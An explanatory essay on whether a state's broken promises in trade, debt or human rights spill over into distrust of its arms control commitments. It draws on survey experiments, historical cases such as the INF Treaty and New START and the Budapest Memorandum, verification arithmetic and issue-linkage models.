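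A government can also limit the damage that violating a treaty does to its image at home. In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked 2,529 Americans about a hypothetical US violation of a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Support for the government was higher if it apologised, blamed a junior official or attacked the treaty body than if it did not respond, although these responses did not undo all the damage. The experiment varied the issue area of the violation but measured the government's image at home, so it does not show whether a trade violation makes anyone doubt a promise about weapons.

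Such excuses may work much less well abroad. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, ran experiments in Japan about its real dispute with China. Ways of backing down that limited a leader's losses at home also made the domestic public think the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not reduce the reputational damage that foreigners imposed. People can therefore worry too little about their country's reputation as well as too much, and foreign partners may still distrust a government that has reassured its own voters.

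Exaggerated fear helps a state win agreements only if its partners know about that fear. An American negotiator who sees no connection between prisoners and tariffs would have to realise that South Koreans do see one. People can sometimes make this kind of judgment. A survey of 1,404 Americans in *audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) found that respondents correctly recognised that an adversary's leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* also found that a sample of "quasi-elites" reasoned about what each side in a crisis thought the other believed. Both studies concern threats, so they are only indirect evidence about treaties.

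### Choosing a trade partner

Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, ran a survey experiment in November 2020 with 4,181 people in the United States and China. Respondents chose between two proposed trade agreements, which differed in whether the partner had kept its promises in trade, military affairs, human rights, the environment and culture. The proposals also differed in whether the partner was an ally or adversary, in existing trade, and in the growth the agreement would bring. The table gives the approximate share of proposals that respondents chose.

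| Issue area of the partner's record | Americans: promises broken, promises kept | Chinese: promises broken, promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 44%, 58% | 38%, 63% |
| Military affairs | 45%, 55% | 45%, 56% |
| Human rights | 45%, 54% | 45%, 56% |
| Environment and culture | No significant difference | Significant but smaller differences |

The partner's record in trade mattered most, as one would expect, making a difference of 14 points among Americans and 25 among Chinese respondents. But its military record also made a difference, of 10 points among Americans and 11 among Chinese respondents. This fits Downs and Jones's view that security is a central area and that environmental breaches have narrower implications. The human rights result does not fit their view, because they expected human rights breaches to have narrow implications too.

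People's choice of partner doesn't show whether they expect that partner to comply, though. Someone might refuse to trade with a government that broke its human rights promises but still expect it to honour a tariff agreement. In a separate experiment on trade promises alone, Schweinberger asked how trustworthy the partner was. The answers accounted for about 60% of the difference in support between reliable and unreliable partners among Americans, and about 40% among Chinese respondents. So even when the breach and the new agreement were both about trade, much of the reaction came from something other than perceived trustworthiness.

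Some of the apparent distrust across issue areas may be a wish to punish. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025) surveyed 1,502 Americans and found strong support for measures such as economic sanctions against uncooperative military allies. People can support punishing an ally economically for its military conduct without distrusting it on economic matters.

Kim's experiment compared a broken promise with a kept one, so part of the 23.3-point gap might be a reward for good conduct. Schweinberger's trade experiment included a group that read nothing about the partner's record. Compared with that group, broken promises lowered support for an agreement more than kept promises raised it, particularly among Americans. If the same was true of Kim's respondents, most of the gap came from distrust caused by the breach.

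### Allies and adversaries

South Korea is an American ally, which may have limited the spillover in Kim's experiment. People tend to blame a friend's bad behaviour on circumstances and a rival's on character. An American who thinks South Korea mistreated prisoners because of an exceptional threat from the North has no reason to distrust it on tariffs, but might take a Chinese breach as a sign of general dishonesty.

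*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) compared China and Japan in a May 2024 survey experiment with 1,515 Americans. Respondents read a scenario in which one of the two countries had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half were also told that the buildup could be seen as breaking the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This lowered the share who would be likely to believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China and 5 points for Japan. The drop for Japan was not statistically significant, although a finer measure showed a small significant loss.

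The question was about "commitments made by China in the future" and didn't name an issue area. A respondent who had just read about a military buildup may have been thinking of military promises, so the 18 points are not a measure of spillover. The breach had no significant effect on how willing respondents were to work with either government. Americans apparently thought it worth cooperating with a country whose promises they doubted, perhaps because they saw a common interest or expected they could check what it did.

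In Schweinberger's trade experiment, being an ally gave less protection. On a scale from −3 to 3, Americans' support for an agreement with an ally was about 1.6 if they knew nothing about its record and about 0.4 if it had broken trade promises. For an agreement with China, the figures were about 1.1 and −0.1. Broken promises lowered support by about 1.2 points in both cases, so the ally kept its lead. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Neither compares how far distrust of an ally and distrust of an adversary spread to another issue area, which is the comparison that matters for an agreement between rivals.

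### Conduct at home and resolve abroad

Goldfien and colleagues studied two areas that are even further apart, a leader's domestic politics and war. Their experiment concerns reputation for resolve rather than compliance, but it bears on how people learn from conduct in a different field. In June 2021 they showed 1,878 Americans profiles of leaders of an imaginary country, Arcadia. Each profile randomly combined five past choices. Respondents then judged whether the leader would send the navy into a disputed sea if the United States blockaded it.

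| Leader's past choice | Rise in the share who thought the leader likely to use force, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sent the military in an earlier territorial dispute instead of making concessions | 26 |
| Ordered violent repression of protests, in which 2,000 civilians died | 24 |
| Took power by killing the previous leader in a coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise over health reform | 7 |
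| Gave a speech at a university despite a bribery scandal there | About 2 |

Repressing protests affected respondents' judgments about as much as fighting in an earlier international crisis did. In a follow-up that asked 486 respondents about an imaginary future leader of China, repression had about two-thirds of the effect of a past crisis on the same measure.

Goldfien and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the costs of each choice resemble those of war, and to how much the leader cares about the domestic outcome relative to foreign policy. They call the second salience. A leader may fight over a minor foreign dispute just to impress future opponents, so observers can't be sure that the leader is really willing to bear the costs of war. A leader facing mass protests is too worried about losing power to think much about foreign observers, so the leader's response is more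 likely to reflect their character.

Their formal model expresses these conditions with two numbers. The first, α, is the probability that standing firm costs the leader the same in the domestic case as in the later crisis. If the costs differ, observers can't infer one from the other. The second, θ, is the importance of the domestic choice relative to the crisis. A domestic choice affects the leader's reputation abroad only if both numbers are above some minimum. Beyond that, observers learn more as either number rises, so a very important domestic choice can reveal as much as a past crisis even though its costs are less like those of war.

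The follow-up experiment separated similarity from importance by describing different responses to a terrorist attack that mattered greatly to the leader in every version. Respondents thought a leader who ordered a lawful police campaign was more resolved than one who gave in to the terrorists' demands, and a leader who had a village burned down was more resolved still. Indiscriminate killing is more like war than policing is, so Goldfien and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity matters separately from importance.

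The salience condition adds to Downs and Jones's argument about shared shocks. A government that keeps a minor trade promise may be trying to look reliable before a larger negotiation, but one that keeps a promise when doing so is very politically damaging probably has some lasting reason to keep it. If this reasoning also applies to compliance, arms control partners should pay more attention to a state's conduct in a politically damaging trade dispute than to its record in routine ones.

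The numbers do not carry over to other issue areas, because killing protesters is evidence of a willingness to kill, which is directly relevant to war, and a steel tariff has no such obvious link to a limit on missiles. But domestic choices affected respondents' judgments even though every profile also included direct evidence, the leader's conduct in a past international crisis.

Foreign publics also seem to consider domestic politics when they judge US promises. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) tested how features of American politics affect confidence in US nuclear commitments to allies. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, their main finding was that trust falls when the American public is polarised, whichever party is in power. Polarisation gives allies a reason to doubt that the next government will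 keep this one's promises, even if no promise has been broken, and that doubt could extend to any issue area.

### Officials, and promises about weapons

None of the experiments on broken promises described here sampled the officials who decide whether to sign arms control agreements. Goldfien and colleagues cite a comparison by Kertzer of 48 pairs of experiments, each run on both elites and the public. Of 162 effects, 88% were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups. Many of the exceptions came from experiments in which elites and the public had to judge each other's behaviour or beliefs. On this evidence, Kim's American results are a better guide to what officials would think than the South Korean ones, which concern beliefs about other people's beliefs. Even so, officials who know a partner's record in detail may react less to one more breach than someone who has just read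 a paragraph about it.

Kim and Schweinberger each tested whether a broken security promise lowers trust or support in trade. Neither asked about a weapons agreement after a broken trade promise. Downs and Jones's theory implies that spillover from trade to security is usually weaker, so it would be a mistake to apply Kim's uncertain estimate of 13 points for tariffs in that direction.

Opinion polls on Europe's trust in the United States come closer to showing whether distrust over trade spreads to defense. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2026 review of polling, *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, reports a considerable drop in trust that the United States would help to defend Europe. The drop came as the Trump administration was threatening new tariffs, but it was also renewing its threats to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark,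 a NATO member. The threats to Greenland gave Europeans a reason to doubt the United States as an ally, whatever they thought of the tariffs.

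## Do governments use a state's record elsewhere when they judge it on arms control?

Governments eventually open many of their records, so researchers can sometimes check how officials judged other states at the time. Most of this research is about resolve, specifically whether leaders who saw a state back down in one dispute expected it to back down in the next. Three well-known studies found that they usually did not.

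According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders during the Cold War drew no conclusions from American conduct in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Mercer (1996) examined three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina, and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, regardless of whether the Allies had kept earlier commitments.

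Mercer's explanation is psychological. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character, and conduct they welcome to circumstances. A state that welcomes an adversary's retreat therefore attributes it to the situation and doesn't come to see the adversary as weak. If the adversary stands firm, which the state dislikes, the state may decide that the adversary is stubborn by nature.

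Downs and Jones see these findings as consistent with their own theory. They agree with Mercer that leaders predict how a state will act from the particular situation or the history of a relationship rather than from its overall record.

### Conclusions drawn before a crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the three studies were wrong to look for the influence of past conduct in what leaders say during a crisis. Leaders in a crisis mostly discuss new information, such as troop movements and the other side's latest offer. Earlier disputes have already shaped their view of what the opponent cares about. A leader who says "they have no real interest in this territory" may be relying on past conduct without mentioning it.

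Argentina relied on Britain's past behavior elsewhere when it decided to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez believed that Britain had always preferred to negotiate over colonial questions since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. The Argentine government concluded that Britain would not fight for the islands, but Britain sent a fleet and retook them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that officials discussed Britain's record before the invasion, so a study of the crisis alone would miss it. The inference drew on cases from different continents and decades, but all of them were colonial disputes.

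To test for such effects more widely, they used data on 2,332 military disputes and threats between 1816 and 2001. They treated a state as having damaged its reputation if it gave in without using force, and assumed the damage faded by a tenth each year. They then compared how often other states started new disputes with it, allowing for power, distance, alliances, democracy and, in most comparisons, how many disputes it had recently been in.

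| State's record | New challenge considered | Difference from a state that had not yielded in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | Any | More than twice as likely |
| Yielded last year | Any, from states it had not yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year | Over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| Yielded over something else | Over territory | Much smaller increase, not statistically significant |

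Outsiders seem to learn from a state's retreats, but the last two rows suggest that they learn mostly about disputes of the same kind. Some of the fifteenfold increase may come from old, unsettled border claims. The smaller effect in the last row narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.067), so the data don't rule out some spillover, but they fit poorly with the idea that one retreat makes a state look weak everywhere.

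In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) argue that leaders use the past to estimate an opponent's interests and its willingness to use force, and that reputations only sometimes carry over from one crisis to another. For instance, they argue that American conduct in Bosnia influenced how Serbia judged American threats over Kosovo. They object that Hopf, Mercer and Press refuted a theory hardly anyone holds, in which past conduct alone determines whether others believe a threat.

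### Belief in a threat and belief in a promise

A reputation for resolve makes a state's threats more believable, but it doesn't show whether the state will keep an arms control promise when it could gain by cheating. American resolve may have helped persuade Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but it didn't guarantee that Syria would comply. In August 2013 the Syrian military killed about 1,400 people in sarin attacks near Damascus, and President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its arsenal. Harvey and Mitton attribute this partly to the American record of using force in earlier crises, and in 2016 they wrote that Syria was continuing to comply. The next year, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun.

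*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* criticises recent research for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation. An article in War on the Rocks does cite research on reliability, finding that countries which keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than those that break them. That is a reputation for compliance, but both the record and the new agreement concern alliances. Finding out whether officials also use a state's record in a different area requires cases in which a state broke its word in one area while negotiating about weapons in another.

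### Two defaults and the nuclear negotiators

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble, defaulted on its domestic bonds and suspended some private payments to foreign lenders. Sixteen days later Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Moscow and agreed to share early warnings of missile launches. Each also promised to remove about 50 tonnes of plutonium from his country's weapons programme. Officials had presumably prepared these agreements before the default, but Clinton still signed them after it.

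The financial crisis alarmed American officials, who feared that unpaid scientists and guards would sell nuclear material or expertise. They responded by offering more help. In January 1999 Clinton proposed raising spending on securing weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union by almost two-thirds over five years. He worried that Russia might be unable to protect its nuclear material, which is different from suspecting that a government willing to cheat bondholders would also cheat on missile agreements.

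Russia's shortage of money did affect one of its disarmament promises. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had to destroy 1% of its 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by April 2000. It missed the deadline, citing lack of funds, and the other members gave it more time. This is the kind of shared shock that Downs and Jones describe, and anyone who had seen the default would have had good reason to expect the delay. The default would have been little help in predicting what Russia would do about START II, the 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because ratifying it required little money. The Russian parliament put off ratification twice, after the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998 and during the Kosovo war, before approving the treaty in April 2000.

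Argentina defaulted on its debt in December 2001, while INVAP, a company owned by an Argentine province, was preparing to build a nuclear research reactor near Sydney. Australia had reason to ask whether the company could finish the job, but it let the project continue, and the reactor started up in 2006. The two governments had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement four months before the default, and it took effect in 2005. Argentina also remained in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports.

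Neither default is known to have made another government doubt the country's promises about weapons. But these are easy cases for the segmented theory, because the main victims were banks and bondholders rather than the governments negotiating about weapons. Argentina had also accepted inspections by a joint agency with Brazil and by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so its partners did not need to guess its intentions from its finances.

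### Unpaid UN dues and the banana dispute

Downs and Jones give two examples of their own. In the first, officials in the UN Secretary-General's office knew that the United States was behind on its UN dues, and European officials knew that it had paid its NATO bills. Each group also knew about the other record but planned according to the one that concerned it. Downs and Jones cite no documents for this, but it is plausible. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion, mainly because Congress was withholding money to force reforms, and in 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million subject to conditions. Because the dispute was with the UN bureaucracy, NATO had little reason to expect the same treatment.

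Allies noticed the US arrears to the UN. In 1995 the British foreign secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, complained to the General Assembly that members could not go on enjoying representation without taxation, obviously referring to the United States. But Britain remained one of Washington's closest military partners. It would probably have done so even if the arrears had somewhat damaged its trust, because it had no comparable alternative.

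The second example is a dispute over bananas. The WTO had found that the European Union's import rules discriminated against Latin American bananas, which American companies distributed. In April 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the WTO authorised the United States to impose tariffs on $191 million of European goods a year. Americans complained about European protectionism and lack of commitment to multilateralism, but Downs and Jones say the dispute barely affected the allies' ability to fight the war together.

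But the war is a weak test of trust. American commanders could see each day whether European aircraft were flying, and the European governments had their own reasons to stop a war nearby. The European Commission also conducted the trade dispute, while national governments ran the war. Trust could have fallen without anyone having to act on it. An agreement that the Europeans could break in secret, and whose benefits arrived years later, would have been a better test.

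### One arms treaty as evidence about another

A state's record on one arms control treaty should be likely to affect how far it is trusted on another, because the same leaders and often the same officials deal with several treaties. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The administration still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, which included on-site inspections on a scale Moscow had never accepted. But in August 1988 the administration announced that it would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in 1989, and the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991.

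Officials may have set the condition because they feared that a government that broke one treaty would break the next. They may also have been using the new treaty as leverage to get the radar removed, which would make the condition a linkage penalty. They signed the INF Treaty in the meantime, which suggests that distrust alone does not explain the condition.

In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. In the same years it reported that Russia was complying with New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended New START for five years, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States had found Russia in compliance every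 year since 2011.

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| What it limited | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers |
| Inspections when the INF violation came to light | None since 2001 | Up to 18 a year |
| US finding on Russia, 2014 to 2020 | Violation | Compliance |
| US decision | Withdrew in 2019 | Extended in 2021 |

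American officials judged Russia's compliance with New START by its record under that treaty. They knew Russia had violated the INF Treaty but did not treat this as proof that it was cheating on New START. This is good evidence against the strictest form of general reputation, in which one breach destroys all trust. It is weaker evidence that the violation had no effect on trust, because the administration could have become more suspicious of Russia and still preferred a treaty with inspections to no limits and no inspections.

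Others in Washington wanted to link the two treaties. In 2017 the House passed a defence bill that would have barred spending on an extension of New START until Russia complied with the INF Treaty, but this condition did not become law. In *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty*, Kortunov (2018) considered the extension uncertain and accused Washington of giving up a long tradition of keeping strategic arms separate from other matters in the relationship. He also wrote that Russian leaders still reminded Americans of George W. Bush's decision to leave the ABM Treaty, and blamed it for reversing the improvement in relations after the Cold War. That exit was lawful, so the lasting resentment resembles what Schmidt found among the fellow members of abandoned treaties. This resentment did not stop Russia from signing New START in 2010.

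Russia's violation of New START fits a prediction based on its earlier INF violation, but its conflict with the United States over Ukraine is a more likely cause than a general disregard for treaties already evident in 2014. In January 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the State Department found that it was violating New START by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two violations also differ in kind, since the first was a secret missile programme and the second an open refusal to admit inspectors.

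### Libya, the Iran deal and Ukraine

The best-known examples of governments learning from a broken promise involve assurances to states that give up weapons. Libya abandoned its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In March 2011, when NATO members and others began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. North Korean officials brought up Libya again in May 2018, when the US national security adviser, John Bolton, suggested it as a model for North Korea's disarmament.

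North Korea's inference from how the United States treated Libya to how it would treat North Korea is reasonable. A state that disarms cannot easily recover its weapons if the other side changes its mind. American military power makes the problem worse because it makes a promise not to attack harder to believe, even as it makes threats more believable. But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so what later happened to Libya cannot explain why it acquired one. North Korean officials were also defending a policy in public, and may say something different in private.

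The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Five weeks later, Kim Jong Un met President Donald Trump in Singapore. The withdrawal evidently did not persuade North Korea that talks were useless, but meeting the American president was valuable to Kim in itself and required no trust. In August, according to Iranian media, North Korea's foreign minister said in Tehran that his country would preserve its nuclear knowledge because American hostility would never end. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told him that the United States did not honour any of its obligations. Only Rouhani made a claim about American promises in general, and the withdrawal had just hurt his country.

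In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned in March 2014 that Ukraine's experience had seriously undermined the credibility of such assurances, with profound implications for nuclear non-proliferation. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the memorandum when it said Ukraine would accept no substitute for full NATO membership.

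Ukraine came to distrust written security assurances as a type of promise, whoever made them. Although the United States and Britain had not attacked Ukraine, and the memorandum did not oblige them to defend it, Ukraine wanted a treaty commitment to its defence from them instead of another written assurance. Not all other governments concluded that disarming is a mistake. Kazakhstan, which had received similar assurances on the same day, ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2019. It may have had no realistic way to acquire nuclear weapons, but it did not have to join another treaty against them.

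All three cases are about security. They show officials using a state's treatment of others to judge its promises about weapons, which the strictest version of the segmented theory rules out. They do not show anyone using a state's record on trade or debt to do this.

### Lawbreaking as a sign of danger

A breach might also change what others think a state intends to do. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that violations of security commitments make a state look dangerous as well as unreliable. When limits on arms or the use of force are written down, everyone knows in advance what conduct is acceptable. A breach draws attention to what the state has done, suggests that it does not accept limits, and gives other states a common signal to act on. They may ally against the violator, build up their own forces or refuse informal favours such as overflight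 rights.

Blandford's main example, like Press's, comes from the 1930s. From 1933 to 1938 Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles by rearming, moving troops into the Rhineland and annexing Austria. Britain and France did little, partly because many people had come to think the treaty was too harsh. In March 1939 Germany occupied the remaining Czech lands, breaking the Munich Agreement it had signed less than six months earlier. Britain then pledged to defend Poland.

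Press found that German leaders gave little attention to whether Britain and France had honoured their commitments, while in Blandford's account British leaders gave close attention to whether Germany had. Both can be right, because the two governments were judging different things. German leaders wanted to know whether their opponents would fight, and the military balance helped them to judge that. British leaders wanted to know whether Hitler would respect a limit he had accepted. Mercer's theory predicts the same difference, because states welcome an adversary's retreat but not its breach of a treaty. Blandford therefore thinks Mercer and Press were wrong to generalise from resolve to reputation as a whole.

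The effect of the breach is hard to separate from that of the act itself, though. The occupation of Prague would have alarmed Britain even without the Munich Agreement, because Hitler had until then claimed only to be uniting Germans, and most people in the territory he occupied were Czech. Blandford accepts that arming and using force are threatening in themselves, and claims only that illegality adds to the effect. The contrast between the breaches of Versailles and Munich is some evidence for this, but they also differed in what Germany took.

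In 1946, after disputes over Eastern Europe, President Harry Truman ordered his special counsel, Clark Clifford, to assess how well the Soviet Union had kept its agreements. This is a rare documented case of a government reviewing a rival's record across many agreements. Most of the promises concerned the political future of countries that the Soviet army occupied, so they were already closely related to security.

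Blandford does not apply the argument to every kind of lawbreaking, and accepts that a government which breaks a trade agreement in a recession is probably no more likely to violate a military alliance. For the argument to apply more widely, observers would have to see any breach as evidence that a government lacks restraint. Under Mercer's psychological theory, rivals could see breaches this way, because each may blame the other's tariffs on bad character instead of pressure from a steel lobby. The banana dispute suggests that allies, at least, can call each other protectionist without feeling threatened.

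### Verification in place of trust

Arms control negotiators often try to depend less on trust by using verification, the independent checking of compliance through satellites, data exchanges and inspections. A state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat, and a partner that discovers cheating early can respond before it suffers much harm.

Suppose an arms agreement is worth 10 to a government if the other side complies. If the other side cheats and nobody notices, the government loses 30. If it discovers the cheating early, it loses only 5. Let *c* be the probability that the other side complies and *d* the probability of discovering any cheating early. The agreement is worth signing if

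10*c* > (1 − *c*)(5*d* + 30(1 − *d*)).

Now suppose a trade violation lowers the government's estimate of *c* from 80% to 70%.

| Chance of discovering cheating early | Lowest probability of compliance at which signing is worthwhile | Value of the agreement before and after the trade violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 2, −2 |
| 50% | 64% | 4.5, 1.75 |
| 90% | 43% | 6.5, 4.75 |

Without verification, the loss of trust is enough to prevent the agreement. With good verification, it makes the agreement less valuable, but the government still signs. An observer who saw only the signature might wrongly conclude that the trade violation had not affected trust. The table also leaves out the deterrent effect of inspections on cheating.

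The extension of New START fits this pattern. American officials had years of inspections and data to rely on, so they had little need to judge by Russia's record under the INF Treaty, where inspections had ended in 2001. But inspectors need visas and access, and once Russia refused them in 2022, American officials could no longer confirm much of what they had known before. They had to rely more on satellites and on their general view of Russia. A state's record in other areas should therefore matter most where negotiators cannot design good inspections or where a partner can shut them down.

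### Agreements that governments never attempt

Distrust may also prevent negotiations or narrow what they cover. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to check that a tremor was an earthquake rather than an underground explosion. By 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three. The two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance, but not underground.

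The 1963 treaty was partly a success for cooperation between states that distrusted each other, but anyone studying only compliance with it would miss the effect of distrust on the ban they did not sign. That distrust came mainly from their military rivalry. If a record of broken trade or debt agreements had a similar effect, it would be even harder to find, because officials rarely write down why they never proposed a treaty.

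Schmidt's count of ratifications reflects refusals to join a treaty, but not treaties that nobody drafted. In the example above, the trade violation would rule out agreements without verification and leave only those with it. These might all work well, and a researcher who examined them would find no sign that trade had affected arms control.

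## Can formal linkage replace a reputation that does not spread?

Even if breaking a trade agreement does not make arms control partners more suspicious, governments can still arrange to penalize the violator in arms control. This is called issue linkage. Because it works through penalties rather than through beliefs about the violator, it could deter breaches even where a state's reputation in one issue area does not carry over to any other.

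### Telling distrust from punishment

A linkage penalty is easy to mistake for a loss of trust, since both follow a breach and both can reduce cooperation in another issue area. Downs and Jones propose distinguishing them by where a government reduces cooperation. A government that doubts a partner's reliability protects itself by cooperating less where it would suffer most from another breach. A government that wants to punish cooperates less where doing so will hurt the violator most. For example, if a country breaks a fisheries agreement, a neighbour that now distrusts it might stop relying on it for electricity. A neighbour that wants to punish it might tax its main export, even though buying that export carries no risk.

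Downs and Jones consider the sanctions on Iraq for violating its weapons inspection agreement a punishment. The UN Security Council kept a ban on Iraqi oil exports after the 1991 Gulf War. Buyers had little reason to fear that Iraq would cheat them over oil, but oil was the country's main source of income. The Council also tied the end of the ban to disarmament, not to Iraq's reliability as a supplier. Other parts of the sanctions look more defensive, since a government that simply expected Iraq to rearm would also have stopped selling it weapons.

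The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO because of its human rights record. Downs and Jones point out that it did not threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and that most states made no threats at all. If China's human rights record had been evidence that it would break trade rules, other trading countries would have had reason to worry too. WTO members did take precautions against Chinese trade practices when they admitted China in 2001, such as a special safeguard against surges in its exports, but these reflected doubts about its economic system.

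The test is inconclusive when one measure serves both purposes. For example, a government that stops selling military technology to a state that broke an arms agreement both protects itself and hurts the violator.

### How linkage adds enforcement

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that two parties who face several repeated dilemmas can sometimes cooperate on all of them, even if cooperation on some would be irrational in isolation. Suppose a state would gain 5 by cheating on issue A but lose 8 in future cooperation there, while on issue B it would gain 4 and lose only 2. If the agreements are separate, the state keeps the one on A and breaks the one on B.

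Now suppose the state's partner will end cooperation on both issues if the state cheats on either. A state that cheats on one may as well cheat on the other, since it will lose both agreements anyway. It therefore compares a total gain of 9 from cheating with a total loss of 10, and keeps both agreements.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Cost in lost cooperation | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
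| A alone | 5 | 8 | Keeps A |
| B alone | 4 | 2 | Breaks B |
| A and B linked | 9 | 10 | Keeps both |
| B alone, with a greater temptation | 6 | 2 | Breaks B |
| A and B linked, with a greater temptation on B | 11 | 10 | Breaks both |

The punishment for breaking A is 3 more than it needs to be, and the punishment for breaking B is 2 too small. Linkage uses the surplus on A to cover the shortfall on B. If the temptation on B rises to 6, the shortfall grows to 4 and the surplus no longer covers it. The state then breaks both agreements, although it would have kept A if the two had not been linked.

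The gain from linkage therefore depends on the two issues being different. Conconi (2018) explains in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* that linking two identical and unrelated issues achieves nothing, for the same reason that a second loan did not deter Cole and Kehoe's borrower from defaulting.

If the burden of compliance fluctuates, as Downs and Jones argue, linked deals with a small margin are risky. Suppose the temptation to breach B is usually 4 but rises to 6 in one year out of ten, at random. There is then a 65% chance that a bad year will destroy both agreements within a decade. If the state expects this, it will also value future cooperation less, and a linked deal with a margin of only 1 may fail even in an ordinary year. Governments could avoid the problem by allowing temporary breaches of B for a fixed penalty, but this would weaken the deterrent.

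### When linkage helps and when it harms

The example assumes that some of the power to enforce A is going unused. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, studies a case where all of it is in use. Two countries have already cut their tariffs as far as they can without tempting each other to cheat. They also want higher taxes on polluting production, but find these harder to enforce. If they link the two issues, they can use the threat of a trade war to support higher pollution taxes. But that threat was already needed in full to keep tariffs low, so they have to accept higher tariffs in return.

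Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement and finds it unavoidable when a government's gains from one policy do not depend on the other. Limão's example is car tariffs and whaling rules. Car tariffs and missile limits are presumably another such pair, so a government that uses trade to enforce arms control may have to accept somewhat less free trade. A government that cares more about limiting missiles might reasonably do so, but the exporters who lose sales may not accept it.

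Linkage can also create enforcement, which allows more cooperation on both issues. This happens when a state would gain less from cheating on both issues together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. In the example above, if the temptation on B rose to 6 but cheating on both gained only 9 instead of 11, the linked deal would survive. Limão shows that tariffs and pollution taxes can interact in this way. A tariff on foreign cars makes domestic factories produce more, which increases pollution and makes the pollution tax more valuable. A government that has broken its promise on tariffs therefore gains less by cutting its pollution tax as well.

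For linkage to create enforcement, the pollution must cross borders, governments must care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports must not be too powerful. If those industries are powerful, a government that has raised tariffs to help them will also want to cut their taxes. Limão doubts that linkage will create enforcement for poor countries, which may care little about pollution.

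*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001) is more favourable to linkage. In its basic model, a single agreement covering every issue is best, and rules that restrict linkage, such as GATT's, only make countries worse off. Even when cheating on several issues at once is especially profitable, separating the issues does not help, because a state could still cheat on all of them together. But in this model the temptation to cheat on each issue is fixed and known to everyone, so it leaves out the danger that an unexpected rise in one temptation will destroy agreements that would have survived on their own.

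Spagnolo does identify one case in which linkage can do harm. A government might delegate some decisions to an independent agency, such as a central bank, which makes it harder for the government to break several promises at once. Delegation helps most when breaking them together would be especially profitable. Linking the issues may reduce cooperation if it requires the government to take those decisions back and the issues have similar amounts of spare enforcement.

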